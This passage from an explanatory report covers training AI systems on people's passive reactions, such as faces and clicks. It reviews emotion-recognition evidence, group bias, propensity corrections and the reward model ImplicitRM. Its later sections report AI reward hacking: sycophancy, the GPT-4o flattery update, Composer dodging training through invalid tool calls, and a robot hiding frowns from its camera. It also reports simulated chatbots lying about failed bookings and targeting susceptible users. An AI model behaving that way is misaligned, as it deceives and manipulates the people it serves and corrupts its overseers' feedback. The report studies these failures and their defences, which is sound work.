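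Scientists hoped that machine learning would settle the dispute. In a 2026 paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Barrett and colleagues analyzed machine-learning studies from both camps. They concluded that the models merely reproduced the assumptions and examples that researchers had built into them, according to a Ukrainian press report, InternetUA's *Від усмішки Мони Лізи до судових вироків* (2026). This is plausible, because software that has to divide every face among a fixed list of emotions will find those emotions in any face. In 2005, for example, software rated the Mona Lisa as 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry, according to Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026).

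According to the analysis, people in Western studies scowl in about 35% of episodes of anger. The rest of the time they do something else, such as bang a fist on the table.

Scowls can still help identify anger even if people scowl only 35% of the time when they are angry. If they scowl only 10% of the time when they are not angry, one scowl raises even odds of anger to 3.5 to 1, a 78% probability. But if they also scowl 30% of the time when they are concentrating, a scowl raises even odds that a reader is angry rather than concentrating to only 1.17 to 1.

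People seem to scowl for many reasons. A 2021 study by Barrett and others used photographs of professional actors portraying detailed scenarios. According to The Next Web's *Why emotion recognition AI can’t reveal how we feel*, 839 volunteers first rated how strongly each scenario evoked 13 emotions, and the researchers sorted the scenarios by the median rating. The actors used different faces for the same emotion and similar faces for different emotions. For example, someone might laugh when portraying anger or scowl to express concentration, according to Northeastern Global News' *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements–and neither can AI*. When other volunteers judged the faces without the scenarios, their judgements didn't reliably match the ratings of the same faces shown with the scenarios.

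Actors perform for an audience, so the study is better evidence about which faces people find fitting than about which faces they make when alone at a laptop. Research with posed photographs has a similar weakness. Babies, at least, rarely see the exaggerated expressions that emotion researchers use, according to KU News' *Babies rarely see exaggerated facial expressions used in emotion research*.

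Human observers make the same mistakes as software. The Swaddle's *Why We Really Shouldn’t Be Training AI to Decipher Facial Expressions* recounts an experiment described by Aleix Martinez, an engineer at Ohio State University. People who saw a close-cropped photo of a man's face thought he was furious, but the full picture showed a footballer celebrating a goal. The consequences of such mistakes can be serious. At the trial of Melissa Lucio, whom Texas sentenced to death in 2008, a Texas Ranger testified that her lowered head and averted gaze meant guilt. InternetUA reports that the conclusions of Barrett and colleagues about such inferences helped stop the execution in 2022, although an appeals court refused to overturn the conviction in 2026.

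Five researchers from different camps spent two years on an earlier review of more than 1,000 studies and reached agreement, so this is not just one camp's opinion. Barrett, one of the five, said of the software, in a remark reproduced in the Association for Psychological Science's *Members in the Media*: "They can detect a scowl, but that's not the same thing as detecting anger."

The opposing view is that faces carry a lot of reliable information, and that critics set the wrong test by asking whether each of six emotions has exactly one expression. Alan Cowen of Hume AI and colleagues published the largest study supporting this view in *Nature* in 2021. They used a neural network to identify 16 kinds of expression in six million online videos from 144 countries. Each kind tended to occur in particular situations, and about 70% of these associations held across 12 regions of the world. The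 network learned the 16 categories from human raters, so its classifications may reflect their assumptions about what expressions mean, but those assumptions alone wouldn't explain why similar expressions occur in similar situations.

A study of married couples also used facial movements without having to decide what anyone was feeling. Researchers at Binghamton University filmed 27 couples while one partner talked about a personal problem and the other offered support. As the Italian news agency AGI reports in *Sorrisi e sguardi, cosa rivela il volto sulla felicità di coppia* (2026), software measured 20 facial movements 25 times a second in one minute of video from each couple. How closely the partners' faces moved together in time helped to separate the 13 couples with high scores on a marriage questionnaire from the 14 with lower scores. Counting smiles would have missed this, because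 two couples can smile equally often even if the partners smile at the same moments in only one of them. With so few couples, the result needs repeating.

The two camps may partly be answering different questions. Van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger try to bring them closer on this basis, and note that theories of basic emotions focus on how emotions evolved. A developer who wants training labels instead needs to know how much more often a particular movement follows a good outcome than a bad one in a particular situation.

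EMPATHIC was built around that question, so part of the criticism doesn't apply to it. It never labeled emotions, and the rules of the driving game, rather than somebody's opinion about the face, determined which events counted as good or bad. The variety of angry faces also matters less. If people don't scowl in 65% of their angry moments, the mapping will miss many bad outcomes, but a missed reaction only means less signal, provided the developer doesn't count it as approval.

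The meaning of an expression still depends on context. A person may scowl when losing money in a game and also when concentrating on a difficult proof. If the system carried over odds of 3.5 to 1 from the game, it would penalise answers for making people think. InternetUA reports that Barrett and colleagues recommend testing the same varied data against different theories and taking the voice, the words and the context into account. For a reaction mapping, this would mean adding the situation to its inputs, which requires known rewards from many kinds of situation. Those are easy to get from a driving game but not from an ordinary conversation.

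### From one group to another

A reaction mapping can learn only from the people in its training data. For EMPATHIC these were mostly computer science students, and for IFLLM they were crowd workers whose webcams passed a calibration test.

Lisa Feldman Barrett has argued that emotion-reading technologies ignore growing evidence that expressions aren't universal, according to Northeastern Global News' *AI systems claiming to ‘read’ emotions pose discrimination risks*. This evidence includes a 2014 paper, listed on her website, which used data from a remote culture to show that people don't perceive the same emotions in faces everywhere. Cowen's 70% is compatible with this, since the other 30% differs between regions, but a developer can't know in advance which part a particular smile belongs to.

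Software can also add errors. In 2018, Lauren Rhue ran photographs of about 400 professional basketball players through two commercial emotion detectors. One rated Black players as angrier than white players even when they smiled to the same degree. The other rated Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous. The study tested old emotion detectors, not reaction mappings, so it suggests that reaction mappings could have similar biases but doesn't measure them.

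Age, disability and neurodivergence can affect the signals more directly. Parkinson's disease can leave a face almost motionless. Drooping eyelids or thick glasses hide part of the contrast between iris and white that webcam gaze tracking depends on, and a squint makes the two eyes point in different directions. Dyslexic readers tend to read slowly whatever they think of the text, and some autistic people look away from a screen to concentrate. It is hard to say how large the resulting errors are. The accuracy figures for IFLLM cover all workers together, although each worker gave some demographic information in a questionnaire, and no published audit seems to compare a reaction mapping's accuracy across such groups.

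In an invented example of unequal error rates, two groups of users each dislike 20% of the answers they get and scowl at half of those. The detector also mistakenly registers a scowl on 10% of the answers group A likes and 25% of the answers group B likes.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a real scowl | 10% | 10% |
| Answers with a false scowl | 8% | 20% |
| All answers with a recorded scowl | 18% | 30% |
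| Share of recorded scowls that are real | 56% | 33% |

Both groups are equally satisfied, but group B looks much less satisfied. If people in group B ask most of the questions about, say, disability benefits, the answers on that subject will seem worse than the rest, and training will change answers that were fine.

Comparing only answers that the same person read would remove the false impression that group B is dissatisfied. It wouldn't make group B's scowls any more informative, and those scowls would still be weighted the same as group A's.

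The more reliable check is to collect explicit ratings from every group and measure the mapping's accuracy for each. That is difficult with volunteers. Of the roughly 200 ratings at Google, a group that made up 5% of the developers would have supplied about ten if it rated as often as the others. Measuring accuracy for small groups will probably require paying people to take part.

### From the recorded to everyone

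Some reactions never reach the training data. The propensity is the probability that a given person's reaction to a given output enters the data. If propensities differ between people with different opinions, the data is biased even when every label is correct.

Inverse propensity weighting is the standard correction. It counts each recorded reaction as 1/p reactions, where p is its propensity, so that someone who had a one-in-ten chance of getting into the record stands in for ten similar people. With N users, the estimated average opinion is

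(1/N) Σ oᵢ yᵢ / pᵢ

where yᵢ is the opinion of user i (1 for approval, 0 for disapproval) and oᵢ is 1 if the sensor recorded the reaction and 0 if it didn't. Since oᵢ equals 1 with probability pᵢ, the average of oᵢ/pᵢ is 1, and the estimate is right on average.

For example, suppose 600 people read an answer on laptops and 400 read it on phones. The laptop cameras record half of the reactions, but the phone cameras record a tenth because people hold their phones at odd angles.

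| | Laptop | Phone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Readers who approve | 480 (80%) | 120 (30%) | 600 (60%) |
| Recorded reactions | 300 | 40 | 340 |
| Recorded approvals | 240 | 12 | 252 (74%) |
| Recorded approvals divided by the propensity | 480 | 120 | 600 (60%) |

The unweighted reactions give an approval rate of 74%, and ten times as many readers would give the same figure. Weighting restores the true 60% but adds random error, because each phone reaction now counts five times as much as a laptop reaction, so a few untypical phone users can shift the result. By a common formula, (Σw)²/Σw² with weights w = 1/p, the 340 weighted reactions give about the same precision as 192 equally weighted ones.

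Weighting works only if the propensities are right. If the developer believed that phones caught 20% of reactions, the estimate would drop to 54%. Weighting also assumes that the phone users on record resemble those who are missing, which is doubtful when a reaction affects whether it is recorded. IFLLM's software filled in placeholder values whenever it detected that a worker wasn't looking at the screen, so when a bored worker looked away, the data missed that reaction. Weighting can't represent a group with a propensity of zero, because there are no reactions to weight.

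Quality control can remove real reactions from the data. Chang and colleagues found that some workers in IFLLM barely read the answers, and designed their filters to catch this. That is sensible for a study of reading, but on a real website, someone who skips an answer may be reacting to it, and a developer who applied the same filters would delete that reaction.

### What silence means

A harder problem comes up when the record contains only one kind of reaction. Suppose a system logs only the times people smile at an answer. Some of the people who didn't smile disliked the answer and others liked it without showing it, but the log doesn't distinguish between them.

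Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, who are not the group behind *DRIFT*, address this problem for actions such as copying a chatbot's answer. Copying is a command rather than passive feedback, but the mathematics is the same for a smile. They write

Y = Y* × T

where Y is 1 if the user copies the answer, Y* is 1 if the user likes it, and T is 1 if the user is inclined to act at all. This gives four groups of answers, and only one of them leaves a trace.

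| Likes the answer (Y*) | Inclined to act (T) | Copies it (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | No |
| No | No | No |

Their method, ImplicitRM, estimates two probabilities for every answer: r, that the user likes it, and p, that the user is inclined to act. Apart from a small constant that keeps the calculation stable, the probability that the user liked an answer without copying it is

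P(liked | not copied) = r(1 − p) / (1 − rp)

If users copy only answers they like, the effect of a missing copy depends on how often they copy the ones they like. Consider an answer that a user has a 60% chance of liking (r = 0.6). If it answers a factual question, where people often copy what they need, the probability that a user who likes it will copy it (p) might be 0.9. If the user doesn't copy it, the probability that they liked it falls to 0.06/0.46, or 13%. In a casual chat, p might be 0.1, and the probability falls only to 0.54/0.94, or 57%, so the missing copy is almost no evidence that the user disliked the answer.

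Training alternates between two steps. In the first, two small networks on top of a frozen language model estimate r and p, and the method uses these estimates to divide each uncopied answer among the three silent groups. In the second, the method holds this division fixed and adjusts both networks to fit it. A copied answer counts as fully liked, and the uncopied answer from the casual chat counts as 57% liked and 43% disliked.

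Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is unbiased if the division into groups is correct. That is a large assumption, because copying depends only on the product rp. If people copy an answer 18% of the time, r could be 0.6 and p 0.3, or the reverse. The two networks' losses are also symmetric, so swapping the two estimates would fit the data equally well. A developer can't separate liking from the inclination to act using the log alone. One option is to collect a small set of explicit ratings. Another is to assume that the inclination depends only on the kind of request, so that among answers to similar requests, the ones people copy more are the ones they like more.

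To test the method, Wang and colleagues converted three collections of explicit ratings into likes and dislikes and simulated which likes would lead to a reaction. They then measured how much of the variation in the original labels each method explained on test data (R², where 1 is perfect).

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating silence as dislike | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
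| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Best of the other methods | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Inverse propensity weighting alone helped little because, in this comparison, it still counted silence as dislike. ImplicitRM outscored the best alternative by 0.03 to 0.05, a much smaller margin than over the naive approach, and another method had a lower average absolute error on two of the three datasets. Both parts of ImplicitRM seem to matter. On PKU-SafeRLHF, its score fell from 0.79 to 0.68 when it ignored silent likes, and to 0.65 when it didn't estimate how the inclination to act varied.

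ImplicitRM helped most when reactions were rare. On UltraFeedback, it beat the naive approach by about 0.65 when one in ten liked answers led to a reaction, and by about 0.10 when nine in ten did. Facial reactions are usually rare, which suggests that a developer should never record a neutral face as disapproval.

However, real reactions may not behave like simulated ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they treat every observed action as a sign of liking. This assumption mostly holds for copying, apart from the occasional misclick, but not for smiles, since people also smile at bad answers out of frustration or because an answer is absurd. A version for sensors would need flip rates like those in *CleanRM* as well as propensities, and estimating both would require even more explicit ratings.

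### Momentary reactions and considered judgements

A patient who asks a medical chatbot about a lump might grimace at the correct answer, that it is probably cancer and needs a biopsy this week, and smile at a false assurance that it is nothing to worry about. A system that converts these reactions into training labels would label the false answer as better.

The label accurately records how the answers felt to the patient, and none of the errors described so far occurs here. The patient paid full attention to both answers, the camera measured the face correctly, and the face showed what the patient felt. The mapping suits this patient's group, and no reaction is missing.

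The smile is still the wrong label for the patient, who needs the biopsy. With hindsight, almost anyone would prefer to have heard the truth. That preference is a considered judgement, made on reflection and with the relevant facts, rather than a momentary reaction. Cui and colleagues' private reward function R could stand for either. The smile is good evidence about R if R is comfort in the moment, but it is misleading if R is what the patient would endorse on reflection, and neither a better camera nor data from a million more patients would correct that.

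A patient who grimaces when a chatbot explains a cancer diagnosis is reacting to the cancer, not to the chatbot. A developer can account for this by comparing reactions to two explanations of the same diagnosis. Since the bad news is the same in both, any difference in the reactions may show which explanation was kinder. But a vaguer explanation might also produce a milder grimace, because the patient hasn't yet understood it.

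Asking for an explicit rating on the spot wouldn't solve the problem, since a patient relieved by false reassurance may well press the thumbs-up button. The timing and the patient's knowledge matter more than the type of feedback. A clinic could ask a month later, after the biopsy, but only patients who were told the truth would have had one. Those who were falsely reassured might still be grateful.

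Some patients prefer not to hear a prognosis and would say the same after long reflection, so a developer who assumed that patients would always want more information on reflection would be overruling them. The chatbot can ask beforehand how much a patient wants to know. If the patient grimaces during the conversation, the chatbot can pause and check what they have understood, but the grimace shouldn't count against the diagnosis.

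## When the system learns to produce the reaction

If a patient smiles at a chatbot's false reassurance and the developer records the smile as approval, that label is wrong. A chatbot trained on thousands of such labels will give false reassurance more often. Training now rewards the chatbot for producing smiles, which were originally used as evidence about its behaviour. Researchers debated this problem long before anyone could train a chatbot on smiles.

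### Hibbard, Yudkowsky and the smiley faces

Bill Hibbard, a visualisation specialist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001) that highly intelligent machines should have human happiness as their reward. He thought rules for robots would always be ambiguous, so he wanted to give machines values instead. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this ability permanently into more intelligent machines, which would be rewarded when people were happy and penalised when they were not. In the terms of this report, he wanted to use a fixed reaction mapping as the reward function of a superintelligence.

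Hibbard proposed that machines predict people's future happiness as well as read their faces. He also warned against reducing the goal to one number, such as average happiness, because a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence objected that a machine could satisfy this goal by drugging everyone or by making huge numbers of tiny mannequins with happy faces. Hibbard replied in a May 2003 email that an intelligent machine would look at long-term effects and learn to connect happiness with family, freedom and health, and unhappiness with drug addiction. In a 2006 draft book chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether Hibbard's machine would fill the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces".

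In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard called the assumptions contradictory because the machine would have to be clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face. He had also revised his proposal. In an email of 5 June 2006, he quoted a 2004 paper in which machines keep relearning what happiness looks like and are rewarded when people agree that they have it right.

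Yudkowsky replied in a later email that month that telling two things apart is different from putting them in the right category. Any computer can tell a photograph of a smile from a drawing of one, because the pixels differ. Whether both count as smiles depends on the rule the machine has learned. If its examples are three human smiles marked "good" and some dogs, cats and boats marked "bad", then "human smiles are good" and "anything shaped like a smile is good" both fit every example, and more computing power won't settle which rule the designers meant.

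In his last email in the exchange, Hibbard argued that people broadly agree about what a human is, so a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify things as they do. He added that he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from his 2001 paper, though he saw no chance of that.

Hibbard was largely right about recognition. A current language model can easily explain that a microscopic smiley face isn't a happy person. But this ability protects people only if the reward depends on it. Yudkowsky's later essay *Magical Categories* shows that even perfect recognition would not be enough. A machine rewarded only for real human smiles could fix real human faces into permanent smiles. Under the 2004 version, it could mass-produce things that resemble people saying they agree.

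The objection depends on five premises, and present systems meet some of them.

1. The training examples fit more than one rule, and the machine may learn the wrong one. This is true today. For example, the complaints in WildChat taught a reward model to dislike proper refusals until Peng and colleagues corrected the labels.
2. Training favours whatever scores well under the learned rule, regardless of what the designers meant. This is also true of any system that learns from a reward.
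3. The machine can get high scores in ways that help nobody. This is partly true. A chatbot can choose flattering words, but it can't rebuild people or the physical world to suit its reward.
4. The fault stays hidden while the machine is weak, because pleasing people is then its only way to get smiles. This is partly true as well, since tests miss some faults and catch others.
5. By the time the fault shows, nobody can correct it. This has not been true so far, because developers have been able to withdraw chatbots that behaved badly. Yudkowsky's claim was about a superintelligence, though. He wrote in an email of 6 June 2006 that its makers' frowns would then count for little against a vast number of smiley faces.

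The first two premises are enough to cause trouble on a small scale. The last one turns that trouble into a catastrophe, and experiments on current chatbots can't settle whether it is true.

### Pleasing, changing and tampering

A system can get a better reaction without doing better work in three quite different ways.

A chatbot trained on people's facial reactions can learn to please them instead of helping them. For example, someone might show it a business plan with a budget shortfall. Praise would make the person smile, while pointing out the shortfall would make them frown but save them money. If the chatbot praises the plan, the camera correctly detects a real smile, even though the praise didn't help. Researchers call this habit of telling people what they want to hear sycophancy.

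A system can produce the reaction by changing the person. For example, a companion chatbot might encourage a lonely user to see less of their friends, until its messages are the best part of the user's day and even a poor one gets a smile. Yudkowsky's drug is an extreme version of this. Such changes are harder to detect than flattery, because the user would probably also rate the chatbot highly if asked.

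**Tampering with the sensor or its classifier.** A household robot that controls the lights might dim them just before it does something its owner dislikes, so that the camera doesn't record the frown. The robot wouldn't need to understand cameras to learn this. If the system treats a missing face as a neutral reaction, dimming the lights leads to a higher reward than a recorded frown, so training will reinforce it.

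Cursor, which makes a code editor, found something similar in its coding model, Composer. The model calls tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of the training data. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as negative examples.

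Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. This is harder to correct, because some clarifying questions are useful. According to a summary on daily.dev, a site for software developers, Cursor drew its rewards from real use and released a new version every five hours. The measured improvements were small, with edits persisting 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages falling by 3.13%. Composer is one of the closest real cases to passive feedback because keeping an edit, while not a passive reaction, isn't a deliberate rating either.

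In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard addresses machines that alter their own observations. He defines the reward by the state of objects in the machine's model of the world rather than by what its sensors record. The robot would then gain nothing by dimming the lights, because its owner would still be just as annoyed. But a designer would have to specify what a contented owner looks like in the machine's learned model, which again raises the question of which rule fits the examples.

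### Choosing the best of many answers

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters, as a predicted smile might stand in for a good answer. Raising the proxy without improving what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking. A proxy that is useful under weak optimization can become harmful when a system optimizes for it strongly.

Suppose that half of a chatbot's answers are dull, 49% are helpful and 1% are flattering but false. Their true values to the reader are 0, 10 and −10, respectively, but their proxy scores are 1, 2 and 3. The chatbot writes several answers, and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

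| Answers to choose from | Average proxy score | Average true value | Chance of keeping a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.51 | 4.8 | 1% |
| 4 | 1.98 | 8.6 | 4% |
| 16 | 2.15 | 7.0 | 15% |
| 64 | 2.47 | 0.5 | 47% |
| 256 | 2.92 | −8.5 | 92% |

With four answers to choose from, selection mostly removes the dull ones, so the true value nearly doubles. With 64, the chance that at least one is flattering and false is nearly 50%, and choosing by the proxy always selects such an answer. The proxy score rises with each row of the table, so a developer who watched only that score would think the system was steadily improving.

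Training in rounds has the same effect. If the chatbot wrote four answers at a time and learned to imitate the winners exactly, two rounds would be equivalent to choosing from 16 answers, and four rounds to choosing from 256. Keeping the groups of candidates small is therefore no protection if training goes on long enough.

True value falls in this example because the proxy consistently overrates one kind of answer. Random errors would do less damage. If they followed a bell curve and varied as much as the answers' true values, the highest-scoring of 100 answers would still be about 1.8 standard deviations better than average, compared with 2.5 for a perfect measure.

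### Hearts at Meta

No published experiment seems to have trained a chatbot on involuntary reactions for long enough to show whether this happens. The closest experiments used deliberate ratings or simulated users.

At Meta, Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million chatbot messages to predict which would receive a heart. They then trained three versions of a Llama model, varying only the weight of predicted hearts in the reward (0, 0.1 or 0.3). The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

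| Weight on hearts | Hearts per 100,000 messages | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 110 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 128 | −16% | 2.8% |

The smaller gain in hearts is barely distinguishable from chance, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 19%. The larger gain is well supported, with an interval of 19% to 37%.

People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. The trained models learned this pattern. Both generated about half as many follow-up questions as the original. One responded to a greeting with a message about how nice the chat had been, and the version with the highest weight repeatedly produced goodbyes in response to a user who was typing gibberish.

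However, the farewells explain little of the gain. At the highest weight there were about 2,080 more of them per 100,000 messages. If each was twice as likely as an average message to get a heart, they would account for only about 2 of the 28 extra hearts. Most of the rest probably came from the warmer tone that Han and colleagues noticed, which included more exclamation marks and good wishes. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. Some of those users may have been better off with a warmer chatbot, but hearts alone can't show whether they were.

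The reward model predicted hearts well, with a correlation of 0.95 between its average score and the rate of hearts in live tests across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. A better predictor might learn that farewells attract hearts only at the end of a chat, but it would still score warmth above substance if people give hearts for warmth.

### Simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied more serious harm in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B with KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models.

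In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the chatbot badly if it mentioned the error, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users asked about political topics, and the chatbot learned to agree with even the most extreme views.

A third setting is a simple example of the system changing the person. Users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who did had a good experience in the simulation and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more users made the harmful choice. Williams and colleagues concede that this setting is unrealistic.

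Their most worrying result is that a chatbot can learn to target people who are easy to influence. In simulated therapy conversations, most users rewarded sound advice, but a few rewarded encouragement to give in to a harmful urge. Even when these few made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to identify them from their background descriptions and encourage the urge, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It learned to do this because treating the two groups differently earns the most reward. The descriptions implied that the susceptible users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which made them easy to identify, but the result also held without that hint.

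The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce such strategies when the feedback rewards them, and the same happened with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. The experiment can't show how many real people give feedback like this. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority would be enough, and that testing the idea on real users in these settings could be unethical.

### The GPT-4o update

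OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the best-known case with real users, an update to GPT-4o. GPT-4o was then a main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

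The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and recent data. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The ratings therefore probably contributed, but they have not been shown to be the only cause.

The company's tests also failed to prevent the release. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released the update after a trial with a small number of users went well. That trial measured thumbs ratings, users' preferences and usage patterns, so it tested for the same approval that the model had been trained to earn.

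*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that this wasn't peculiar to one update. The study examined real conversations with a chatbot and flagged those that might leave users with less control over their own beliefs or decisions. The flagged conversations had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. This is a correlation among the few people who rate, but training on those ratings could encourage the behaviour that the study flagged.

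*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how a mild preference can turn into strong behaviour. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, RLHF ends at the policy

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y) / β)

where π₀ is the starting model, r is the learned reward and β sets the penalty for drifting away from π₀. To a first approximation, sycophancy grows if agreeable answers from the starting model have a higher average reward than its other answers. Suppose that 30% of the starting model's answers agree with a user's mistake, and that raters prefer an agreeable answer to a correction 62% of the time, a lead of 0.5 in r. With β = 1, the share of agreeable answers rises to 41%. With β = 0.1, it rises to 98%.

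The raters in this example are only slightly biased, but the trained model agrees with the mistake almost every time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies similar reasoning to biases caused by a change in the rater's state. Passive feedback would be especially prone to these biases, because a camera or pulse sensor records little except the person's state.

### Are involuntary reactions easier to exploit?

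Passive signals are arguably harder to manipulate than explicit ratings. A chatbot can ask for a thumbs-up or make a user feel guilty about withholding one, but it can't slow a user's pulse just by asking. People may also politely give a high rating to a long, dull answer they stopped reading, and a pointer log would show where they stopped. Noise offers some protection too, because training can learn little from reactions that are only weakly linked to the answers. But this protection shrinks as the data grows, and a system can exploit the systematic error that remains.

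Passive reactions may be easier to manipulate than ratings because people have time to think before they rate an answer. A reader who realises that a compliment was empty can withhold the thumbs-up, but the device has already recorded the smile. Jokes, suspense and outrage hold people's attention whether or not an answer is correct. The IFLLM forest favoured answers that people read further into, so a chatbot could raise its reward by putting the one useful fact in the last line.

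The models that Chang and colleagues trained on pointer labels didn't do this, and they wrote shorter answers. But those models learned from a fixed set of labels on other chatbots' answers, so they could not have been rewarded for a new trick. The danger arises when a model is trained in repeated rounds on readers' reactions to its own answers.

Sensors could also make it easier for a model to single out susceptible users. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that most annotators share. With a user, it has a good deal of information from the conversation. If it also had camera data on the user's face after every answer, it could learn much faster whether flattery works on that person.

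Involuntary reactions are probably easier to exploit than ratings, because people have no chance to correct a first impression. They can correct it when they give a rating, although the GPT-4o update suggests that they often don't. A direct test would train one copy of a model on reactions and another on ratings from the same people, both for many rounds, then compare the results with judgements by informed reviewers.

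### Defences

**Limiting drift from the starting model** is the standard precaution. Its main benefit is that it slows the damage, which leaves more time to notice a problem. In the RLHF example, raising β from 0.1 to 1 cut the final share of agreeable answers from 98% to 41%. But a useful habit with the same starting share and the same reward advantage would also stop at 41%, because the penalty applies equally to good and bad changes. Han and colleagues used such a penalty, and the farewells still multiplied.

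**Held-out explicit judgements.** A developer can keep some deliberate ratings out of training and stop optimising when those ratings no longer improve. In the best-of-many example, that would be at about five answers. The check works only if the judges don't share the proxy's weakness. The GPT-4o trial did not meet this condition, so the judges should include people who know the facts and have no reason to enjoy the flattery. Using the same judgements to choose among hundreds of model versions will also gradually turn them into another proxy.

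Averages can hide harm to a minority. If 2% of users are susceptible, a random sample of 500 conversations includes only about ten with susceptible users. Williams and colleagues found that their harmful models often scored about the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and that any difference disappeared when only 2% of users were susceptible. Adding safety data to the training data improved the test scores but hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up three quarters of the total.

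Explicit judgements can also constrain training. Suppose an unnecessary farewell lowers the helpfulness score by 0.1 and raises the predicted-heart score by 0.4. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the farewell raises the weighted sum by 0.05. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when helpfulness is already high, which would rule out this trade-off. They did not test this, and a helpfulness score is itself a proxy for helpfulness.

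A **delayed follow-up question**, asked a week later, would expose the lie about the traveller's ticket, because the traveller will have found out at the airport that it doesn't exist. In its first statement about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Asking later corrects hasty or uninformed judgements, but it doesn't help with a user who never learns the truth or who has come to depend on the chatbot.

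Using the later answers as a reward is also risky, because a system rewarded for a person's satisfaction next month has a stronger incentive to change that person in the meantime. Some theoretical work predicts that manipulation will get worse over longer horizons. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training was too unstable to show a significant increase in harm. Until there is better evidence, it seems safer to use the later answers to check a model than to train it.

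**Flagging cases for review.** A system can also use reactions to choose conversations for human review, without turning them into labels. If a user frowned, a reviewer would read the conversation and decide whether the answer was at fault. Noise does little harm here because a false alarm takes only a few minutes of the reviewer's time. But a flattered user doesn't frown, so the reviewer also needs a random sample of conversations and some of those that users seemed to enjoy most.

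The protection weakens if the reviews feed automatically into training. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded but began to discourage users from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed this behaviour, which was also harder to spot. Cursor treats each reward hack as a bug report, which is more promising because engineers look for the flaw in the reward instead of only deleting the examples that expose it.

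Flagging gives a system less to gain from producing a reaction than the other defences do, but it also gives up most of the volume of labels that makes passive feedback attractive. If reviewers had read only 500 of the roughly 36,000 turns at Google, only those 500 would have labels, and the reactions to the rest would only have helped choose which turns to review.

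## How people change their reactions when they know

A system trained on people's reactions can learn to provoke them, and people who know about the training can change their reactions deliberately. They may exaggerate a reaction to teach the system, hold one back because they dislike being recorded, or fake one to get the behaviour they want. A mapping from reactions to labels that was fitted to spontaneous reactions can assign the wrong labels in all of these cases.

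### Exaggerating to teach

In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Guangliang Li, Hamdi Dibeklioğlu and colleagues describe a large experiment on this at a science museum in Amsterdam. They asked 561 visitors, aged 6 to 72, to train a computer character to play a version of Super Mario Bros for up to 15 minutes. Visitors pressed one key to reward the character's latest actions and another to punish them. The character used TAMER to learn from these key presses. A camera on the screen filmed each visitor's face.

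The researchers told about half of the trainers that their facial expressions would count too, and instructed them to look happy or sad to match the key they were pressing. The character actually learned only from the keys, because reading faces live in a busy museum was too difficult. More than half of the trainers saw a leaderboard with the scores of relatives or friends training their own characters in the same room.

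Li and colleagues excluded 63 of the 561 people, leaving 498. Of those excluded, five had no parental consent, three had never played the game, and most of the others had misunderstood the instructions, pressed keys at random or interrupted their families. The researchers also discarded the facial recordings of 31 people for reasons such as a covered face or chewing gum. They give this as 5.5%, which is a share of the original 561, so the 31 may include some of the 63 already excluded. The facial results therefore come from between 467 and 498 people.

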